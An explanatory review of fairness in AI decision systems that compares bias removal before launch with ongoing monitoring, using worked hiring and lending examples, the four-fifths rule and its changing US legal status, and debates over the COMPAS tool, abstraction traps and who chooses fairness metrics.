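# Removing bias during design or monitoring after launch: two approaches to fairness in AI systems

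## What fairness means in AI systems and when it is checked

Research on fairness in AI examines whether systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or medical care treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Law or ethics forbids unjustified unequal treatment based on a protected attribute. One approach, design-time bias removal, is to change the data, the training or the decision thresholds before launch to make the system fair. The other, continuing monitoring, is to measure repeatedly how the system treats groups while it is in use, with someone responsible for acting on the results.

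A hiring model shows where each approach applies. Suppose an employer gets more applications than its recruiters can read, so it uses a model to score each applicant and invites everyone above a cut-off to an interview. The organisation that builds the model is the developer, and the one that uses it to make decisions is the deployer. They may be the same company, though often the employer buys the model from a vendor.

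### From choosing a target to retiring the system

The developer first has to decide what the score should predict. The employer wants good employees, but nobody can directly observe how good an employee is, so the developer picks a stand-in, such as performance reviews, sales figures, or whether earlier recruiters hired the person. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2023), warns that this choice can itself make a system unfair, since a stand-in may correlate with a protected attribute or measure one group less accurately than another.

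*AI Fairness in Practice*, a workbook for civil servants by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), describes a medical case in which hospital administrators wanted a model to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The designers used each patient's past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Patients from racial minorities had lower costs because they had faced barriers to getting care, so the model gave them lower need scores than equally ill patients from the majority.

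The data come next, typically records of past applicants and what happened to them. If recruiters undermarked people from certain backgrounds, that bias is in the labels the model is trained to reproduce. If engineering courses have long been mostly male, an engineering degree is partial evidence of an applicant's sex. Deleting the column for sex doesn't solve much, because other columns still partly indicate it.

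Developers can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, they can collect more data on groups with few records, drop or reweight suspect examples, or change labels (pre-processing). Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels, and developers can add a fairness metric to the quantity that training optimises (in-processing). A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats two groups, with a stated value that counts as fair. After training, developers can still alter the model's outputs, for instance by moving the cut-off (post-processing).

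Before launch, the developer tests the model on records kept out of training, ideally group by group. An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. The ICO gives the example of a facial recognition system with a 10% error rate overall but much worse performance for minority groups. Old test records can also give misleading results if applicants have changed since the records were collected. Design-time bias removal covers all the work before launch, from choosing the target to the last test.

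Continuing monitoring starts at launch and has to cover more than the model. Recruiters may defer to the scores too readily or override them, and may do either more often for one group than for another. A recession or a new recruitment campaign also brings in applicants unlike those in the training records. This is an example of distribution shift, a change after training in the people or circumstances a system handles. The employer might also start using the interview model to rank staff for promotion, although nobody tested it for that purpose. Any of these can cause fairness drift, which is a change in the fairness metric over time. The term applies even if nobody has altered the system or can find a cause.

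Then the developer updates the model, often with data that the model's own decisions helped to produce. Those data don't show how rejected applicants would have done. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data later used to train or evaluate it. The ICO gives an example from job advertising: if an algorithm shows computer engineering adverts to an audience that is 90% men because the historical data had that pattern, the adverts help to maintain it. Eventually the employer retires or replaces the system, and the ICO wants organisations to plan for that too.

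### Counting errors in two groups

Judging whether the hiring model is fair requires counting its errors. A confusion matrix sorts the model's decisions into four cells by comparing each one with the truth. Invited applicants are true positives if they would do the job well and false positives if they would not. Rejected applicants are false negatives if they would have done the job well and true negatives if they would not have. The figures below are invented and cover one round of hiring.

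| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| True positives (invited, suitable) | 80 | 24 |
| False positives (invited, unsuitable) | 20 | 6 |
| False negatives (rejected, suitable) | 20 | 16 |
| True negatives (rejected, unsuitable) | 80 | 54 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer invites. It is 50% for Group A (100 of 200) and 30% for Group B (30 of 100). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so Group B's is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The hiring model does not meet demographic parity, which requires every group to have the same selection rate and therefore an impact ratio of 1.

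The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants who get an interview invitation, which is 80 of 100 in Group A and 24 of 40 in Group B. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants who get one, which is 20 of 100 in Group A and 6 of 60 in Group B. Equalised odds holds when both rates are the same in every group. The model fails this test as well, since a suitable applicant has an 80% chance of an interview in Group A and a 60% chance in Group B.

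Precision is the share of invited applicants who are suitable. It is 80% in both groups (80 of 100 in Group A and 24 of 30 in Group B), so the model is fair by this metric. A vendor could truthfully report equal precision while a critic truthfully reported a 20-point gap in true positive rates for the same 300 people. Raising Group B's true and false positive rates to match Group A's would lift its impact ratio to 0.88 but cut its precision to 73%, which illustrates a general conflict between metrics. Someone has to choose a metric, and the ICO advises organisations to record which one they chose and why.

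The table also assumes knowledge that employers rarely have, which is how the 170 rejected applicants would have performed. The ICO gives the similar example of lenders, who never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Calculating selection rates requires only a list of who applied, who was selected and which group each person belongs to, which is probably a large part of why regulators and auditors rely on them so heavily.

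### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), and other federal agencies jointly adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The hiring model's ratio of 0.6 is well below that threshold. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) later discussed how to assess adverse impact in hiring tools that use AI, and cited the same guidelines.

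The guidelines treat 0.8 as a warning sign, though people often use it as a pass mark. A ratio above 0.8 can still amount to adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference could easily be chance. In that case the agencies may look at evidence from a longer period, or from use of the same procedure elsewhere.

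In a small group, a single decision can change the impact ratio substantially. If Group B had 10 applicants instead of 100, and the employer invited three of them, the ratio would again be 0.6. One more invitation would raise it to 0.8 and out of the warning zone. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a single number with a fixed threshold therefore raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. The problem gets worse when auditors examine combinations of attributes, such as older women from one ethnic minority, because each further split leaves fewer people to count. Ferrara proposes replacing the fixed threshold with statistical tests that take group size into account.

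A good impact ratio can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara gives the example of a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out and the selection rates match. Individuals are still judged by different rules depending on their group.

The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the US Justice Department, the guidelines are still in effect but unconstitutional. Under disparate-impact liability, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to. The office objects that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects alone, whatever their likely intent, and so push them to make decisions by race. It also regards a race-neutral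 step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. By that reasoning, retuning a hiring model to raise its impact ratio for race could be unlawful, which would be a serious problem for some kinds of design-time bias removal.

The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Employers still have good reason to calculate the ratio, because these changes do not repeal the statute. The National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims,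 and that a growing number of states and cities are adding their own requirements.

### What the two sides disagree about

The healthcare model illustrates the case for settling fairness before launch. Its fault lay in the target, which monitoring could easily have missed because a comparison of predicted and actual costs might have shown an accurate model year after year. Leslie and colleagues argue that the goals and policy choices behind a system do much to determine how fair it is, so important decisions are made before anyone writes code. Developers also have the most freedom at that point. They can pick another target, gather different data or drop the project before any applicant has lost an interview, whereas monitoring detects unfairness after the system has already treated people unfairly.

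Advocates of continuing monitoring can reply that a pre-launch test covers only one model, one cut-off and one set of past applicants. All of these change in ordinary use, so an employer may learn little about the new situation from the old result. Some unfairness arises only after launch, from how recruiters use the scores or from training the model on its own past decisions. A developer can try to anticipate such problems but can't measure them in advance. The standard can also change. An employer that tuned its model to the four-fifths rule in 2023 used a threshold whose legal basis the Justice Department rejected three years later.

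Most authors and laws combine the approaches. The ICO tells organisations to decide at the start how they will deal with bias, and to monitor performance across groups after deployment, more often where wrong outputs would do more harm. The 1978 guidelines also combined the two, long before machine learning reached hiring. An employer with two about equally valid selection procedures should use the one with less adverse impact, then keep records of the procedure's effects by race and sex, and review it when it may have gone out of date.

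So the dispute between the two approaches is narrower than it sounds. It is about how much a good result before launch can guarantee, whether the next month of work should go into design or monitoring, and who is responsible for a system that passed its tests but turns out to be unfair two years later.

People often confuse monitoring, auditing and governance when they discuss how AI systems are checked for fairness. Monitoring is repeated measurement, such as a monthly table of selection rates by sex. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria, done once or repeatedly by the system's owner or an outsider. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires one. Governance here means having the authority to change or stop the system. An employer may have an excellent monthly table that nobody with authority reads, and an auditor who finds an impact ratio of 0.6 may have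 no power beyond reporting it.

Monitoring for fairness requires both measurement and the authority to act on the results. The ICO advises organisations to use what they learn from monitoring to improve a system, or to withdraw it if serious risks remain that they can't reduce. It also wants people to have a simple way to contest decisions, and organisations to record how often human reviewers override the system. The EEOC guidelines put some pressure on employers to measure impact. If an employer has kept no impact data and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, federal agencies may infer adverse impact.

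Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute, and they differ a lot in what they can show. A theorem can prove that a guarantee is possible or impossible under stated assumptions, but not whether a particular employer's applicants fit those assumptions. Experiments can identify causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the population a corrected model is used on, though they often use stored datasets where nobody's job is at stake. Long-run records from fields such as surgery and property tax can show whether fairness metrics changed over years of use, but often not why. Case reports, like the one on Amsterdam's trial of a corrected welfare model, describe one organisation's attempt in detail but can't establish how typical it was. Published audits contain only what auditors could measure with the access they had, which may leave out much of what happened to the applicants.

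## How bias is removed during design

The simplest approach is to delete the protected attribute, so that the model never receives an applicant's sex or race. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) tested this on four public datasets. They trained a decision tree on each, with and without the protected attribute, and measured the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable predictions. On US census records, used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, the gap between men and women was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. Deletion worked best on Dutch census data, where it still left a gap of 17.9 points, down from 34.9.

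Even after a developer deletes the sensitive column, the remaining columns can reveal the attribute. The US census data had a column for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveals the sex of most married people. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such stand-ins "redundant encodings". Several columns that are each only weakly correlated with sex can also reveal it together. A developer can delete the most closely correlated columns too, but in Kamiran and Calders's tests this typically reduced accuracy as well as the gap between groups.

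Deleting a protected attribute is also a weak defence against a complaint. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe the Apple Card case, in which married women noticed that their credit limits were much lower than their husbands'. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on gender. Even if that was true, other data could have stood in for gender. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act addresses this problem by forbidding less favourable treatment because of either a person's sex or a characteristic that people of that sex generally have.

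The main methods of removing bias during design use the protected attribute, rather than ignoring it, to correct the data, the training or the thresholds.

### Changing the data

Kamiran and Calders's reweighing leaves every training record as it is but makes some records count for more than others. The weight of a record is:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated. The denominator is the share that actually has it. Suppose a lender has records of 50 past applicants from Group A, of whom it approved 30, and 50 from Group B, of whom it approved 10. Half the applicants are in Group A and the lender approved 40% of all applicants, so approved Group A applicants would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records if group and approval were unrelated. They actually make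 up 30%, so each gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67.

| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
| Group A, refused | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Group B, approved | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| Group B, refused | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |

Each group now has 20 weighted approvals and 30 weighted refusals. The developer then trains the model in the usual way, except that an error on an approved Group B applicant counts three times as much as an error on an approved Group A applicant. If the training method can't handle weights, the developer can duplicate and drop records in the same proportions.

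Reweighing guarantees exact demographic parity in the weighted training data, for one protected attribute with two values, but it guarantees nothing about the trained model. Kamiran and Calders argue only that a model trained on balanced data is likely to make more balanced predictions. In a later comparison on four datasets, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) found that reweighted models often still had substantial disparities. One likely reason is that real applicants aren't weighted, so Group B still contains more people who resemble applicants refused in the past. Combinations of attributes are harder to correct. A dataset may disadvantage black women and favour white women, which a single weight for "women" can't fix. Even so, reweighting is simple enough to appeal to public bodies, and Amsterdam used it in its trial of a welfare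 model.

Removing bias also reduces accuracy, and Kamiran and Calders calculated by how much for a model that reproduces every recorded decision perfectly. For each percentage point by which the gap closes, such a model loses a fraction of a point of accuracy equal to the smaller group's share of the records, or half a point if the groups are the same size. In the lending example, where the approval rates are 60% and 20%, closing the 40-point gap would lower accuracy by 20 points. Accuracy here means agreement with the lender's past decisions, so if its staff had refused Group B applicants unfairly, some of the model's new "errors" would correct those refusals.

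Real models usually pay less, because a developer can concentrate on borderline cases. On the US census data, a version that duplicated or dropped borderline records cut a decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. (The tree could use sex when making predictions in this test, though results without it were similar.)

### Changing the training

Agarwal and colleagues instead build fairness into the goal of training. They look for the model with the fewest errors among all those that satisfy a constraint, for example that each group's selection rate is within one percentage point of the overall rate. Ordinary training software can't apply such a constraint, because it adds up errors record by record and a selection rate belongs to a whole group. Their solution is to convert the constraint into a price, using what mathematicians call a Lagrangian:

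total cost = error + λ × (amount by which the model breaks the constraint)

The number λ is the penalty rate. At zero this is ordinary training, and at a very high value the developer gets a model that meets the constraint however many mistakes it makes. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the method searches for it:

1. Train a model with a starting penalty.
2. Measure how far each group's selection rate is from the target.
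3. Raise the penalty on any constraint that the model breaks.
4. Turn the penalties into a cost for each record, and train again.

The search stops when neither a different model nor different penalties would change the sum of error and penalties by more than a small amount. The result is a mixture of the models trained during the search, and the system picks one of them at random for each decision. A developer who doesn't want random selection can try a range of fixed penalties and choose a single model, though it may be slightly less accurate or less fair.

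Suppose a hiring model selects too many people from Group A, and the groups are the same size. In step 4, let an ordinary mistake have a loss of 1, and let the penalties add 0.2 to the loss for inviting anyone from Group A and subtract 0.2 for Group B. If an applicant from Group A has a probability p of being suitable, the expected loss is (1 − p) + 0.2 for inviting them and p for rejecting them. Inviting them has the lower expected loss only when p is above 0.6. For Group B, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.4. Retraining with these losses therefore pushes the model towards a stricter standard for Group A and a looser one for Group B.

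The finished model can make decisions without using anyone's group as an input. But it can then favour Group B only through features that correlate with membership of Group B. These proxies are also the reason that deleting group membership from the data fails to remove bias. Relying on them to correct bias may raise legal concerns.

The guarantee is stronger than the one for reweighing because it covers new people as well as the training records. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the mixture makes almost as few errors as the best mixture of the same type of models that meets the constraint. It also meets the constraint to within a margin that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records for each group. Ignoring constants, the margin is around 10 percentage points for a group with 100 records and around 1 point for a group with 10,000. For equalised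 odds, the margin depends on a smaller number of records, such as those of the *suitable* applicants in Group B.

This guarantee covers demographic parity, equalised odds and several similar metrics, for whichever groups the developer lists. It does not cover equal precision, because precision depends on whom the model selects, which the mathematics does not allow for. A developer who imposes two contradictory metrics gets no useful guarantee.

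The guarantee also applies only to new people drawn from the same population as the training data. Agarwal and colleagues ran tests on data about income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations, and met this condition automatically by splitting each dataset at random into training and test records. Most of the methods they compared removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Experiments that change the population between training and use are a harder test.

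### Changing the thresholds

An organisation can also leave the model alone and change how its outputs become decisions. Narla (2026) points out in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that this suits organisations that bought their model from a vendor and can't retrain it. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do it for equalised odds.

The hiring model from the previous section had true positive rates of 80% for Group A and 60% for Group B, and false positive rates of 20% and 10%. A developer with only these yes-or-no decisions could achieve equalised odds exactly if it randomly withdrew 7 in every 32 invitations from Group A and randomly invited 1 in every 16 rejected applicants from Group B. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 62.5% and a false positive rate of about 15.6%. No other adjustment of the yes-or-no decisions achieves equalised odds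 with fewer mistakes.

The result is unattractive. Mistakes among the 300 applicants rise from 62 to about 78. A suitable applicant in Group B gains 2.5 percentage points, while one in Group A loses 17.5.

The developer can usually do better by using the underlying scores to withdraw invitations from the weakest candidates instead of random ones. Each cut-off gives a group one pair of true and false positive rates, and plotting the pairs for all cut-offs gives the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same pair of rates, so a fixed cut-off for each group works only where the two curves meet. If the scores predict better for Group A throughout, the curves meet only at the ends, where the employer invites everybody or nobody.

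The organisation can solve this by using two cut-offs for Group A. Applicants above the higher one get an interview, applicants below the lower one don't, and a weighted coin toss decides for those in between. This deliberately makes decisions about Group A less accurate, until they are no better than those about Group B. Hardt and colleagues defend the incentive this creates, arguing that the organisation now bears the loss from poor predictions about any group and, unlike the applicants, can improve them, for example by collecting better data.

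"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also proposes a weaker standard, "equal opportunity", which requires only equal true positive rates. One fixed cut-off per group is enough to meet it. The paper compares the options using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with borrowers grouped as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. It assumes a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

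| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one cut-off for everybody, black borrowers who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

Threshold adjustment makes the chosen error rates exactly equal across groups by giving each group its own cut-offs. The proof assumes that the developer knows exactly how scores, groups and outcomes are related, and it does not account for sampling error. The system also needs data on each person's group when it makes a decision. Two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their race. Kamiran and Calders avoided this in their main experiments, partly because an organisation may be legally liable for it. The US Justice Department's 2026 opinion on disparate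 impact makes the practice look even riskier.

Randomized decisions can also vary between runs. Narla got different outputs from otherwise identical runs of the threshold adjuster in Fairlearn, a widely used open-source fairness toolkit, because a random-number setting had no fixed value. This was easy to fix in an experiment, but a rejected applicant might reasonably object that the same application could have succeeded on another run.

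### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees of constrained training and threshold adjustment hold only if the people assessed after launch resemble those in the development data. Suppose a lender uses last year's data to set cut-offs at which 40% of each group qualifies. If a recession then lowers scores more in one group than in the other, the groups will qualify at different rates. Equalised odds is slightly more robust because it can still hold when the number of suitable applicants changes, but it fails if suitable people in one group start getting lower scores.

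The methods also need sound labels, but they rely on them in different ways. Reweighing in effect assumes that approval rates would have been equal without discrimination. This assumption is too strong if part of the gap has a legitimate explanation. Kamiran and Calders give the example of car insurance, where it may be fair to refuse more men than women if the men have had more accidents. Equalised odds treats the labels as correct. If managers gave good workers in Group B bad reviews, the data label those workers as unsuitable, and a model could reject all of them and still have equal true positive rates.

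Narla cites a finding by Sariola and colleagues (2026) that shows how misleading the usual metrics can be. After they resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' success rates, those metrics suggested parity. Data from an audit study, an experiment that tests how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Even with sound labels and a stable population, the guarantee covers only the chosen metric and the listed groups. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases in which scores, outcomes and group membership have the same statistics. In one, the score relies on a stand-in for race, such as the language someone speaks at home, and in the other it relies on wealth, which directly determines who repays. Many people would judge these cases differently, but any metric calculated from scores, outcomes and groups gives the same result for both. Hardt and colleagues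 therefore say that meeting equalised odds should not count as proof of fairness.

Ferrara proposes a further test for auditors who can obtain explanations of individual decisions. The auditor trains a second model to guess each person's group from how much each feature contributed to their result. If the second model guesses better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently.

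### Language models

Large language models, which generate text and can do jobs such as screening CVs, need other techniques. Developers can start with the training text, by filtering out material or adding more of what is missing. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) say in *BiasGRPO* that filtering is often not enough or fails to carry over to other tasks. Part of the difficulty, Anthis and colleagues explain, is that nationality can't be deleted from text the way a column can be deleted from a table. If a story says that Alice found South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, removing Portugal removes the point of the sentence. Models can also infer a writer's age, location and gender from their writing. Filters meant to select "quality" text may exclude some groups' writing more than others'.

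Preference training comes later and teaches the model which of several answers is better. The simplest version, direct preference optimisation, uses a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. Other versions let the model write its own answers and use a second model, the reward model, to score them. Reddy and colleagues use one called group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt the model writes four answers, the reward model scores them, and each answer gets an "advantage":

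advantage = (its score − the average of the four) ÷ their standard deviation

If the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training then makes the fourth answer more likely and the others less likely. This works even if all four answers are biased, and nobody has to define a perfectly unbiased one.

Reddy and colleagues applied the method to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Average toxicity in its text about race, gender and religion fell by about half, from 0.029 to 0.014. Its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 31.2% on ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. On Llama 3.2, a Meta model of similar size, every preference method they tried worsened performance on these questions. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it's unclear how much these results apply to larger models.

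Unsound labels are a problem here too. The reward model learned from three commercial language models, which picked the most and least biased sentences in thousands of sets. Their blind spots could easily pass into the trained model. Human judgements are an alternative, but *C2PO* (2025) notes that many fairness methods already depend on expensive group annotations or hand-picked data.

The easiest option is to write an instruction telling the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies suggested that this could eliminate bias in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested such instructions on hiring decisions with realistic details added, such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups, in both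 commercial and open models. Finding and neutralising the directions in the models' internal activations that represent race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every scenario, and usually below 1%.

The result is impressive, but an employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't edit its activations. There is also reason for caution. Anthis and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who found that similar edits to an earlier generation of language technology mostly hid the bias, because words kept their stereotyped associations with one another.

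All these results are for particular tests, and a general-purpose model has no fixed task. The guarantees for reweighing, constrained training and threshold adjustment each apply to a specified decision, population and list of groups. A language model's developer often has none of these before launch. Anthis and colleagues argue that no single correction could suit every use anyway, because a lender should probably ignore an applicant's sex but a doctor may need to know a patient's. Google had a similar problem in February 2024, when its Gemini model varied the race and gender of people in images even for historical settings where nearly everyone had been a white man. Two components that are each fair can also be unfair when combined.

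Anthis and colleagues argue for the "impossibility" in their title but say they did not develop the argument mathematically. They also say that new definitions of fairness might get around it, and that they have not measured how nearly a model could meet the existing ones. A narrower claim is still possible, such as that a particular model with particular instructions ranks one employer's applicants with equal true positive rates across groups. The model's developer usually doesn't know the instructions or the applicants, so the employer has to do much of the work of removing bias before launch.

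## Arguments over whether fairness can be settled before launch

Critics of removing bias during design argue that its guarantees depend on assumptions that better engineering can't remove, because of the nature of fairness. Defenders reply that relying on monitoring also has serious problems.

Most arguments for continuing monitoring, if they succeed, establish only that nobody can guarantee before launch that a system will stay fair. This is a weaker claim than saying that design work against bias is futile.

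### Fairness of the model and fairness of the process

The best-known argument against locating fairness in the model comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A hiring or bail process is fair or unfair because of what happens to the people who go through it.
2. The model's outputs only partly determine what happens. Recruiters, judges, managers and laws do the rest.
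3. So a developer who shows that a model meets a fairness metric has not yet shown that the process is fair.

They call the mistake an abstraction error. Abstraction is the programmer's habit of describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They identify five "traps" that result from this error.

The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that affects fairness. In an American bail hearing, a judge may see a risk score and then decide whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. A vendor may promise that certain score thresholds keep racial disparity below some level, but judges don't always follow the scores, and some may depart from them more often for one race. Hiring has the same problem. Suppose a model recommends exactly 40% of applicants from each group, and recruiters then invite 90% of the recommended people in Group A but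 only 70% of those in Group B. The invitation rates are 36% and 28%, so the employer's impact ratio is 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the model meets demographic parity.

The portability trap is reusing a tool where its assumptions don't hold. Selbst and colleagues' standout example of portable design is the constrained-training method of Agarwal and colleagues, which works with almost any model. Programmers value that portability, but a definition of fairness that suits hiring may not suit bail, and concerns can differ even between two courts. Selbst and colleagues compare the trap to the failure in West Africa of French-designed light bulbs and generators, whose engineers hadn't considered how villages might share generators or how people paid for electricity.

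The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. In American employment law, the four-fifths rule is only a first step, because an impact ratio leaves out the arguments that follow. The employer can answer that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the complainant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

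The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people behave. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous. Defendants may lie on a questionnaire that asks how many of their friends have been arrested. Criminal sentences also have at least seven traditional purposes, and a score for dangerousness can draw attention away from others, such as rehabilitation and deterrence.

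The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be a technology. If a court released most people charged with non-violent crimes by default, it might not need a risk score for them.

The argument for its stated conclusion seems sound, but it doesn't yet favour monitoring, because a careful developer could avoid several of the traps before launch. Selbst and colleagues themselves recommend pilot studies to learn whether judges will follow a tool's advice. The case for continuing governance also requires that people's responses will change or that nobody can learn enough about them in advance. There is some reason to accept this, since judges may use scores differently once they see them often, and a short pilot would record only their early reactions.

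In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) show how much a design review can catch before anyone builds a system. They point out that abstraction is also necessary, since large organisations can't coordinate without leaving out detail, but that it causes trouble when it leaves out the wrong things. They studied the documents in which the Dutch public employment service invited bids for a system to match jobseekers with work. The documents covered privacy and security at length, but they set no minimum standard of performance, required no comparison between groups, gave jobseekers no way to complain about the system and did not mention discrimination law. The service may already have had a complaints channel, but the tender didn't connect it to the new system.

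Seth Lazar and Jake Stone offer a different reply in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023). They argue that predictions can be just or unjust separately from the decisions people make with them, and that engineers are responsible for making predictions just. They reject both the view that engineers should build just societies and the view that engineers should attend only to a model's performance. If they are right, developers have a definite standard to meet, even though a fair model doesn't guarantee a fair process.

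### Justice along the way

Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, object that a fairness metric describes a single moment. They argue that decisions change people's incentives and opportunities, and therefore the population that the system will later assess. Formal models of lending show that two situations with identical statistics at launch can develop in opposite directions, so a developer can't tell from those statistics alone whether a correction will help the group it was meant to help.

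One of their examples is a study by Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), which applied methods that push a model to admit men and women at equal rates, without using sex as an input, to real computer science admissions data. The models instead relied heavily on an applicant's subfield. They favoured applicants to subfields that already had more women, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down applicants to male-dominated ones, including women. Applicants who worked this out would have a reason to misreport their field, and if enough did, the correction would stop working.

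Fazelpour and colleagues therefore want to judge policies by their whole trajectories. Suppose one policy quickly reaches a good but imperfect state, while another gets closer to the ideal but takes twenty years. Choosing between them means deciding how much injustice people should bear in the meantime, and measuring the final state cannot answer that question. The researchers also prefer policies that still work when circumstances change. For example, a hiring reform that succeeds only if every employer adopts it is fragile, because some employers won't adopt it.

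The strongest opposing view they discuss is that of the political theorist Jon Elster. He thinks social consequences are so hard to predict, and causal claims about them so easy to slant towards a preferred policy, that people should mostly judge the procedure. They should remove known sources of prejudice and error from it and accept the results. Applied to AI, this is a reasonable argument for putting the effort into design.

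Fazelpour and colleagues answer that even a careful procedure sometimes produces results that someone should overrule, and that knowing when to do so requires looking at outcomes. That seems right, but Elster's doubts still apply once a system is running. An employer that sees a gap widen in the third year may not know whether its model caused it. Monitoring can also be too local, because a monthly table at any one company would miss differences between employers. In a simulated job market by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), some employers followed a version of demographic parity and others didn't. Once applicants considered this when deciding where to apply, both kinds of employer could look equally fair by their own selection rates, even when the ones following the rule hired far more people from the disadvantaged group.

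### Who gets to choose the standard

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no arrest in the following two years, black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk". Northpointe, which made COMPAS, defended it by arguing that the label meant a similar probability of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, and Northpointe was comparing something close to precision. A tool can satisfy both standards only if its predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

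The contestability argument builds on conflicts like this one:

1. Reasonable fairness metrics conflict, and mathematics can't say which should give way.
2. The choice is therefore moral and political, and the people affected have a claim to take part in it.
3. Views about what is fair change, through court cases, legislation and campaigns.
4. So a developer can't settle the choice once, on everyone's behalf.

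Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, credits earlier writers with the idea that the choice of metric should be democratic, and argues that the public should also have a say in whether to use an algorithm at all and how to reform the policy around it. Green imagines a risk tool that never makes a mistake. It would satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's, but it would still send a larger share of black defendants to jail before trial, because discrimination has left black communities in conditions that produce more crime. In Green's view, the debate over metrics leaves out the more useful reforms, such as better housing and education, or less severe consequences for people with high scores. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, without any observed rise in reoffending.

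Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, are more optimistic about what formal methods add to such debates. If an elite college would have to accept lower first-year grades in order to admit more minority students, an algorithm can estimate how much lower, and the college then has to state what trade-off it accepts. Green responds that precision about a narrow choice can hide the alternatives. A chart of the trade-offs between detaining and releasing people doesn't show what would happen if the court offered them support instead. A college or a court probably needs both the estimates and someone to ask why only those options are being considered.

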